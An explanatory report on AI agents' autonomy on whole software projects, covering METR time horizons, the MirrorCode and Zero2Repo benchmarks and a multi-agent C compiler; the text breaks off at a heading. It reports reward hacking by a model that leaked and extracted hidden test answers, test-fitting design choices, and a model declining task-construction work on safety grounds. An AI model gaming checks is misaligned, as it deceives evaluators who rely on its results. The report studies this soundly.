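# How far AI agents can carry out a specified digital project, and how much human oversight it still needs

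## What is delegated, and how autonomy is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a command line, in a loop to pursue a goal. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours. People now give agents written descriptions of whole digital projects, such as a program to build, an experiment to run or a document to produce. Each project raises three questions: whether the agent finishes, whether the result is acceptable, and how much human supervision it took to make it acceptable. These need separate answers, because an agent can finish a program that nobody should use, and an excellent program may owe its quality to a person who intervened repeatedly.

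### One small project

The treasurer of a sports club, for example, downloads transaction lists from two banks every month and merges them by hand. She wants a command-line tool, a program started by typing its name into a terminal, to read both files, drop the duplicates and print totals by category. She writes two pages on the layout of each bank's file, the rule for recognising a duplicate, the exact form of the output, and what should happen when a file is damaged. These pages are the specification, the written statement of what the finished work must do, which the agent gets before it starts.

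The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and rules for when to stop. The harness sends the model the specification and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening the first bank's file, and the harness carries it out and sends back the outcome. This repeats until the model declares the job finished or hits a limit on time or text. For this job, the agent might write a first version within minutes, run it on the sample files, find that one bank puts the month before the day, and fix that. It might then write some tests of its own and report that the tool works.

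The agent's own tests are weak evidence, because an agent that misread the duplicate rule will probably have built the same misreading into them. A friend of the treasurer could instead prepare thirty more files with known right answers and keep them from the agent. These would be hidden tests, which are automatic checks of the finished work that the agent never sees while working. Benchmark designers rely heavily on hidden tests, even when the work is a whole program, as in the benchmark MirrorCode, but a club treasurer would seldom have any.

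She can influence the project in four ways. She can write a better specification, for example by taking ten minutes to decide whether two identical card payments on the same day are a duplicate or two separate purchases, so that the question doesn't have to be settled later. She can set permissions. The agent needs to read the bank files and write to one folder, but it doesn't need access to her email or her banking password, and the harness can withhold both. During the work she can steer, which means sending messages or interrupting to correct the agent, redirect it or add information it lacks. At the end she can review the result by running the tool on last year's accounts and comparing its totals with those she worked out by hand. Oversight is the general word for everything people do to keep delegated work acceptable: setting permissions, watching, steering, reviewing and undoing.

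Human effort saved at one stage of a project tends to be needed at another. A vague brief is quicker to write, but the agent then needs more steering or its work takes longer to review. An agent that can write only to an empty folder needs little supervision, because the worst it can do there is fill the folder with useless files.

### Run length, task length and interventions

Suppose an agent works for 25 minutes on a task that would take a skilled programmer a day, and its user intervenes twice. People use all three numbers to measure autonomy, but they measure different things. Run length, which companies can get from logs of real use, depends on the speed of the model and any programs it waits for. A stuck agent can run all night on a task that would take a skilled person an hour. Task length, the time a skilled person would need, is a proxy for difficulty. The number of interventions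 depends on the user as well as the agent, since a nervous user interrupts more.

The "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. The most common confusion is between task length and run length, and it mostly concerns this statistic. The website gentic.news, for instance, described the horizon as how long a model can operate autonomously before its performance degrades or a person has to intervene. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its estimates, explicitly rejects that reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not imply two hours of running.

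Counting interventions leaves out how much of a person's time they take. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured that time directly in a small pilot. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People working with the newer Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A manager deciding whether to delegate probably cares more about active human time than about any horizon, but far less data exists on it.

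### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has kept the method while enlarging the set of tasks. The method starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score as pass or fail. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can under roughly the conditions the agent will face. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mainly uses an expert's estimate.

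Each agent then attempts every task several times, with nobody helping. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and METR fits h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

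For example, in a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon comes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio between the two is about 10.3, and 10.3^β must equal 4, so β is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.59. A 40-hour task, a working week, is 3.34 times as long as the 50% horizon. Since 3.34^0.59 is about 2.05, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + 2.05), or about 33%.

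The curve gives Opus 4.6 a one-in-three chance of completing a week's work, about 81% for a one-hour task and 95% for a five-minute one. Its slope is shallow, meaning the chance of success changes slowly with task length.

### How solid the estimates are

The 33% estimate is too unreliable to plan around. The suite contains no task over 30 hours, so a 40-hour prediction lies beyond the data. The slope is also sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. The March note tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, a better result than it actually achieved. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. With these altered horizons, the chance of success on a 40-hour task is nearer 20%.

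METR's own fitting procedure contained a related mistake until 3 March 2026. It penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release of the suite, has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The lengths of the rest are estimates, and when METR compared such estimates with real timings, it concluded that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Excluding tasks whose text is public lowers the figure to 7 hours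 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems.

By May 2026, the best models had exceeded the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page that month, it warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

On 20 November, METR published results on an extended set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In March, the figure was half a day. The new figure also relies more on guesswork, because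 most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

The trend in time horizons seems more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons changed much more. For example, METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if horizons double steadily, progress in difficulty may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data without assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore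 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

Some successes should not count, so METR searches its runs for reward hacking, which means passing the check without doing the task, and human reviewers rescore the runs that the search turns up. This is usually routine, but in June METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR reported that the resulting horizon depends heavily on how one detects and treats such attempts.

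### Why a 50% horizon does not settle what to leave unchecked

A METR run differs from the treasurer's project in its brief and its review. METR's staff write a complete specification beforehand, and the agent works in an environment built for the task, with nobody steering it. An automatic scorer then reviews the result at almost no cost, and people check the suspicious cases. The horizon therefore describes an agent with an unusually good brief and an unusually good reviewer. A manager who skips the review removes one of the conditions under which the horizon was measured.

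The scoring also treats all failures alike. If the treasurer's tool crashes on the first file, she notices at once and has lost a few minutes. If it silently drops one legitimate payment in three hundred, the error goes into the club's accounts. A tool with a 50% success rate can therefore be worth using when failures are obvious and the task is easy to retry, while relying on one with a 95% success rate can be reckless when failures are hard to notice and the task is hard to retry.

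The 50% is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates the same kind of job every week may therefore see it succeed nearly every time or not at all, and they have to try it to find out which, because they cannot work that out from the horizon.

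A manager would want something like a 99% horizon before leaving work unchecked. On the fitted curve for Opus 4.6, that horizon is about 20 seconds, though this figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. Even at its 80% horizon, an agent that had to complete ten tasks in a row would get all ten right only about 11% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

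METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. METR says that an eight-hour task in its suite resembles what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, not what an experienced employee does in a day, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks are used. The November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and Faisal reports that METR found none of the evaluations good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

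Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the difference using data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. In Faisal's summary, the 80% horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. This matters at an 80% success rate because, if 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to solve 94% of the others to reach it. Weak agents may therefore explain less of the gap than they appear to. The distinction matters less to a manager, because people unknowingly assign impossible tasks and someone still has to check the results.

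## Whole programs built from an exact specification

An agent should have its best chance of building a whole program alone when the specification leaves nothing open and an automatic check catches every departure from it. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to meeting both conditions. In MirrorCode, the agent recreates a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read. In Zero2Repo, it works from written documents and starts with an empty directory. In both benchmarks, people work only before the agent starts or after it stops.

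### Copying a program without seeing its code

If the sports club had an old program that merged the two bank files correctly but had lost the source code (the text a programmer would edit), the treasurer could ask an agent for a new program that behaves exactly like the old one. She wouldn't have to write down the rule for duplicates, because the agent could run the old program on two identical card payments and check the output.

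MirrorCode tests AI agents on this kind of job with 25 real programs, including Unix utilities (small command-line tools), interpreters for programming languages, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Epoch AI developed it with METR. METR also funded the project, according to its April announcement of the first results, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026).

The agent gets the original program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the program on any input it chooses. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download ready-made components. Its tools are a command line, a file editor and a command that scores its current code on the visible tests without ending the session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness condenses the earlier record and the agent continues from the shorter version.

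Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, so a single extra space counts as a failure. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, because an agent that saw them all could look up the right answers in a table instead of building the program. Epoch counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. The solve rate is the share of tasks solved, which is a much stricter measure than the share of individual tests passed.

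Precautions against cheating matter because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers in METR's own task suite. The simplest way to cheat would be to write a new program that secretly calls the original. To prevent this, Epoch AI runs the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program and compares the recorded outputs. Epoch also explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded with the current harness.

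For its leaderboard, Epoch drops the smallest programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. The agent must write each one in two languages, generally Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has far less public code. That makes 30 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and last up to seven days. Many other software benchmarks limit computing to between $1 and $10 per task, which can make a model look incapable when it has only reached the spending limit.

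### What the agents rebuilt

The best-documented case is gotree, a toolkit for reading and editing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. On the main *MirrorCode* page, Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's leading model in the spring of 2026, took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the engineer would need 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast, and each hour of human work it replaced cost between 37 cents and $3.14. These ranges are wide because the estimate of human time is a matter of judgement.

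However, gotree remains unsolved by Epoch AI's own rule. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect and says in its main text that Opus 4.7 solved the task. Whether a user would agree depends on whether their work involves date annotations.

Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch mentions this run to show how much computing it lets agents use. The run shows that an agent can keep working for that long, but not that it succeeded. The leaderboard's current rules would have ended the run after seven days.

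*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56% when Epoch launched the benchmark in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* gives 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs, and when a model failed, it typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs, such as a calendar utility. The June figures include the small programs, so they are not comparable with scores on the current leaderboard. All three companies have since released stronger models, but Epoch still says the benchmark is not fully solved.

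The 56% figure understates what someone with good tests could get from these models. In his newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, and that four more had a run above 99%. A customer can likewise run an agent several times and keep the version that passes, provided the tests can tell a perfect version from a nearly perfect one. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time.

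Four programs never scored above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

Accounts of the largest programs conflict. The Decoder reported that no model had solved any of the large tasks, but Clark quotes the paper's statement that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if "successfully" includes near-perfect results, as it does for gotree, or if Epoch does not class pkl as large. Line counts are a poor guide to the size of these tasks. Clark lists 87,000 lines for qsv_select, a program that selects and reorders columns in a table, and most of that code presumably does something else.

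A reader who commented on *The Epoch Brief* argued that the benchmark overstates the agents' ability. The reader said that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time, and that the training data contains plenty of examples of each piece. This seems true of a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but less so of an interpreter, where the parts that read the code, run it and report errors must all be consistent with one another. Epoch AI also points out that, without the source, the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program instead of translating it piece by piece. Still, a long project is easier than its length suggests if it consists of short parts that can be checked separately, so the objection helps explain how agents can finish projects estimated to take weeks when METR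 put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6, the previous model, at about half a day.

Clark concludes more broadly that agents can now learn how an unfamiliar system works by probing it. This holds when the system responds to every query immediately, correctly and at no cost. Few clients answer questions that way.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) provides more recent results for similar work. It tests whether models can reimplement working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83% accuracy, at an average of $75.83 and 3 hours 20 minutes per test. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were within about two percentage points of it.

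### Building from documents alone

Most people who commission software have no finished copy of it for the agent to consult. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gives the agent two documents instead of a running program. The product requirements document describes what the software must do in normal use, at the limits and when something goes wrong. The interface contract specifies how other programs will use the software, such as each function's name, what it accepts and returns, and which error it raises. The agent decides everything else, including how to organise the code. It must deliver a complete repository, which is a directory containing the code, its configuration and any files that have to be built from them.

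One task shows how exact the documents are. TOML is a file format for program settings, in which a line might read "price = 0.1". The agent has to write a parser, a program that turns such a file into values that a Python program can use. Python normally stores 0.1 as a binary fraction equal to about 0.1000000000000000055, and the small error can matter in accounting. The requirements therefore let programmers who use the parser supply their own function for building fractional numbers, for instance as exact decimals. The interface contract specifies an optional argument for this function, called parse_float.

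To meet this requirement, the parser must pass the converter the characters of a number such as 0.1 exactly as they appear in the file. If it first turns them into an ordinary Python floating-point number, it introduces a rounding error, and a test that expects exactly 0.1 fails. Integers must bypass the converter, so that 1 stays an ordinary integer while 1.0 becomes a decimal. The special values for infinity and "not a number" must go through it.

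Under the last rule, if the converter returns a list or a dictionary (Python's structure for named values), the parser must reject the result, which could otherwise be mistaken for a list or a section of the settings file. The parser must raise a general "value error", not its own "decode error", which is reserved for badly written files. Because the decode error is a kind of value error, an agent that used the wrong one would still pass a loosely written test. The requirements document also lists the wrong behaviours that the tests should catch, such as ignoring the converter or applying it to whole numbers.

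A programmer told only to "support exact decimals" would probably handle the decimals correctly and might well guess that whole numbers should stay as they are, but would not guess the required type of error. Zero2Repo specifies the error type, and 14 of the 18 combinations of model and harness passed all 302 hidden tests for the parser.

The benchmark has 17 such tasks, nine of them in Python and the others in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. They include a library for one-time passwords, a language-processing toolkit and a set of navigation filters, which estimate position from noisy measurements. The agent has two hours for each task. Unlike in MirrorCode, it sees none of the acceptance tests and gets no score while it works, though it can write its own tests. To submit its work, it must write a one-line file. The researchers' software then copies the repository into a fresh environment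 without a network connection and runs the acceptance tests. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once on every task, at high reasoning effort. This table gives the results for the four models they ran in two harnesses and one cheap model.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved, of 17 | Total agent time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
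| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $80.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 5 h 18 min | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $195.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 10 h 14 min | $178.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 6 h 20 min | $58.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | 5 h 7 min | $71.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 3 h 45 min | $16.48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 5 h 5 min | $15.06 |
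| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3.36 |

The best combination of model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, solved 15 tasks. It averaged about 15 minutes and $4.74 per task. The two weakest models solved one task each.

The researchers excluded Claude Fable 5.1 from the comparison because it sometimes declined, on safety grounds, to proceed while they were constructing the tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of Astra on Epoch's software engineering index, at 167 to 164, so Astra may rank first partly because Fable 5.1 was left out.

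Changing the harness changed the scores of Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol by three tasks each. The two OpenAI models did better in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, but Opus 5.5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenCode. Part of the difference is probably luck. If agents had an independent 80% chance of solving each task, two identical agents would differ by three or more tasks over a quarter of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes such differences rarer, but one run per task is too few to separate luck from the effect of the harness. Astra in OpenCode solved a YAML library task that Astra in Codex had missed, but missed four others that Astra in Codex had solved. Together, the two runs solved 16 of the 17 tasks. A buyer therefore can't tell from the model's name alone which of these results to expect.

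### Nearly right

Most of the failed programs came close to passing. Of the 306 runs across all 18 combinations, 134 passed and 172 failed. The hidden tests ran to completion on 121 of the failed programs. Of these, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests, 80 passed at least 95%, and 23 passed at least 99%, while only three passed fewer than half. Opus 5.5 in OpenCode failed one task by a single test out of 388.

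Simple arithmetic shows why an agent can get nearly everything right and still fail so often. If a program faces n independent checks and passes each with probability r, its chance of passing them all is r multiplied by itself n times:

P = r^n

With 500 checks and 99.9% reliability on each, P is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the agent still fails about two projects in five. At 99% reliability, its chance of a perfect result is below 1%, and at 99.99% it is about 95%. An improvement in reliability that a user would barely notice on a small job can therefore produce a large jump in scores on a benchmark of large ones. Having more checks lowers the chance of a perfect result. On gotree's 2,001 tests, 99.9% reliability gives a perfect result only about 14% of the time.

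The formula assumes that checks pass or fail independently, but several checks often depend on the same rule. If the 500 checks covered 50 rules, with ten checks for each, and the agent got each rule right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect result would be 95%. The formula also assumes that all checks are equally hard. If 499 checks were certain to pass and the last had a 50% chance, average reliability would still be 99.9%, but the chance of a perfect result would be 50%.

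The results of Yang and colleagues are more consistent with failures caused by a few hard rules than with many small, random slips. Three of the four strongest combinations each failed exactly two of the YAML library's 507 tests. They may have failed for the same reason, though the researchers did not trace individual failures. The number of tests is also a weak predictor of difficulty. Eight combinations solved a task with 532 tests, while only three solved the language-processing toolkit, which has 197. No combination solved the navigation filters, which have 320 tests. The best attempt passed 316, and the worst that reached the tests passed 151.

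A near miss matters less when the developer can see which test failed, because they can pass the message to the agent, and the repair may take minutes. All-or-nothing scoring is harsh on such work, since a program with one wrong error type gets the same zero as an empty directory. Without the hidden tests, however, the developer has a program that seems to work and can't tell which of its 388 behaviours is wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could find these gaps by checking their work against the public specification before submitting it. That should catch more errors from rules the agent forgot than from rules it misunderstood.

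The remaining 51 unsuccessful runs never got a complete verdict. In 28 the agent hit the two-hour limit, and in 19 it stopped without writing the file that submits the work. Three ran out of tokens, and an interruption cut short the hidden tests of the last. None of these runs involved a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored only 35%, mostly because it was slow. All six programs it submitted were perfect, but it ran out of time on ten others and never submitted one more.

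Somebody watching would have seen most of these failures at once and could have given the agent another hour or told it to carry on, so a little human attention would rescue some of the runs that look worst in the records. The near misses are close to acceptable, but their faults are hard for a person to notice, so even the runs that look best need a thorough set of tests.

### Whether the models remember the originals

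All the public programs in both benchmarks are open source, so the models have probably read many of them during training. An agent might therefore be recalling a program instead of working out how to build it. If so, it would do worse on software that nobody has written before.

Epoch AI accepts that this may inflate the scores. It screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them, and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch concludes that memory did not dominate the results, but it cannot rule out a contribution. That seems about right, because the results show that memorised code is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but not how many points it adds. A model may also know how a popular tool behaves from manuals and forum posts without being able to recite its code. Using Ada gives some protection,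 because an agent that remembers a program in Go still has to rewrite it in a language with different rules.

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose their first 11 tasks from famous projects, to test whether agents could fully rebuild something they had plausibly seen. They replaced project and author names with neutral ones, blocked access to code-hosting sites, and prevented agents from installing the original. They acknowledge that a model may still recognise a project from its behaviour. Their main reply is that no agent solved every task even with this advantage. This only partly addresses the concern, because it shows that memory has limits but not how well the agents would do without it.

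The published results allow a rougher but more direct test of whether memory helped. The 18 combinations succeeded in 100 of 198 runs (51%) on the 11 famous projects and in 34 of 108 (31%) on the six newer ones. The gap is consistent with memory helping, and the researchers think that scores on the famous projects are probably too high. But the newer projects include the navigation filters and may just be harder. The best agent did almost equally well on both groups, solving 10 of the 11 famous projects and five of the six newer ones.

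A project's fame is also a poor predictor of whether agents can rebuild it. Only two combinations rebuilt Click, a widely used Python library for making command-line tools, and only three rebuilt NLTK, a standard toolkit for processing language. Thirteen rebuilt zroar, a little-known library in the young language Zig. If agents were mainly reciting memorized code, one would expect them to rebuild the famous libraries more often.

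Memory probably helps, and probably helps weaker models more, but it cannot account for most of what the best agents did. Testing agents on programs that no model can have seen would give better evidence. Epoch keeps three of its 25 programs private, and Yang and colleagues plan to draw future tasks from recently published projects and, where possible, private ones.

### The work behind an exact specification

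In both benchmarks, the specification is exact because it is based on software that people had already written. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program to find out what the copy should do. This covers the thousands of small decisions its maintainers made, such as what to print when a file is empty. Epoch AI also derived some of the tests from the programs' own test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models.

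Zero2Repo's documents also describe existing programs, even though its tasks appear to start from scratch. Language models read the code, manual and tests from one version of an open-source project, then draft the requirements, the interface contract and the hidden tests. Every requirement must match something the original program does. A version of the original, adapted to the new names, must then pass the whole test suite, which proves that the task is possible. If it fails a test, the test or the documents must be wrong.

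The tests must also reject bad programs. To check this, the researchers deliberately break a working solution, replace it with an empty shell, or add a forbidden shortcut, and each version must fail. In each round of validation, a leading agent also attempts the task, and reviewers check whether the documents state everything the tests examine. Without this review, an agent could fail for not guessing an unwritten rule, and the score would partly measure the quality of the documents.

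The first 11 tasks needed 28 rounds of validation in total, and only one passed in a single round. Yang and colleagues list some of the faults that a single pass had missed, even though the aim was to write exact tests. One test suite accepted a program that read or wrote data when the specification forbade it. Another had no test that would catch a violation of a rule about status codes. One set of tools given to the agent contained the original program, so the agent could have consulted it for the answers.

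After the automated checks, a person still spends one to two hours inspecting each task, or 17 to 34 hours for all 17. Astra in Codex, the best agent, attempted all 17 in a little over four hours. People would spend four to eight times as long inspecting the specifications and tests as the agent spent writing the programs, not counting the time needed to build the validation process and write the original software. For a benchmark, this effort is small because each task is inspected once and any number of agents can then attempt it. Someone who wants one new program has to do all the inspection for a single use, and has no original program to run when the specification and the tests disagree.

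## Large builds that agents ran for days

In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler over two weeks, and an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had up to about 2,000 agents write a web browser in roughly a week. Both had to arrange the checking themselves, whereas a benchmark team had prepared the checks for the projects in MirrorCode and Zero2Repo.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

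A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked agents to write a compiler for C, the language of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and of much other basic software. They had to write it from scratch in the language Rust, without internet access. The compiler had to compile Linux, optimise the programs it compiled, support several kinds of processor, and be compatible with GCC, the standard free compiler. Carlini specified a few points of the design but gave no detail on how to implement them. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones suspects that the prompts contained a lot of expert instruction, and notes that Anthropic released the code without the prompts.

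The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and produced 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The two-week build consisted of nearly 2,000 sessions, which averaged under three hours each even if all 16 agents ran around the clock. Every session started with no memory of earlier ones, so agents had instructions to keep progress notes for later sessions.

The agents shared their code through git, the usual tool for merging programmers' changes. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git blocked the second agent, which then chose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, resolved any conflicts, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem. Carlini gave a few of them ongoing jobs, such as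 removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests to choose from, but it broke down on the Linux kernel, which is one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that used GCC as a reference. It compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. For example, halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among 300 in about nine builds. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files.

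Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback of this kind. Carlini found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check on every change. Carlini also had to think about how the tests reported results, because long printouts fill up the limited text a model can read. Agents also have no sense of time and will spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them. A count of human messages would miss all of this work, even though a test added halfway through a build corrects all 16 agents at once.

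The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that starts on three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC to compile the code that first starts an x86 computer, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, for the demonstration because the new compiler's own were buggy. He tried hard to fix several such limitations, but the fixes often broke something else.

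### The compiler in other people's hands

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile the "hello world" example in its own instructions. According to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a developer's comparison of it with GCC, the compiler failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because it looked in the wrong folders for standard files.

A more serious fault is miscompilation, in which a compiler accepts a correct program and, without warning, produces one that behaves differently. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers on random programs, followed up on a report that the agents' compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one such tool and 5 of 101 from another, although the compiler passed 99% of its test suites.

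Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix. The only other guidance Codex had was GCC and a second established compiler for reference. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of around 200,000 programs from each tool found no miscompilation. No failures in 200,000 tries gives 95% confidence that the failure rate for programs of that kind is below about 1 in 67,000.

Lattner, a compiler engineer who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, judged the work to be a competent textbook design in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). But Lattner also found choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond them. The random programs confirmed that it generalised poorly. However, 11 changes fixed the problem for the part of C that those programs cover, so the design was less tied to its tests than Lattner feared. Regehr still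 considers the bugs elementary, and people who work on production compilers would not regard this one as even a useful prototype.

The speed of the compiled programs is harder to judge. In *CCC vs GCC*, a set of database operations took 10.3 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC without optimisation, and 2 hours 6 minutes, or 737 times as long, with SQLite compiled by the agents' compiler. One query accounted for nearly all of that time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the slowdown is roughly tenfold. The developer attributes this query's slowdown to a small delay repeated a billion times, but a constant delay per step gives the same ratio for any number of steps, and no ordinary processor gets through a billion steps of database work in 0.047 seconds. GCC's version must have taken a shortcut that the other version missed, perhaps because of a miscompilation that slowed the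 query without changing its answer, which a test that only compares answers would never catch.

The same developer compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but could not link them into a working kernel. Carlini's kernel did start, so the difference probably lies in the settings or build tools. Jones found two more gaps, both of which tests built from valid programs would miss. The compiler was very poor at rejecting invalid programs, and at least one of its optimisations had code but did nothing.

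### Two thousand agents and a browser

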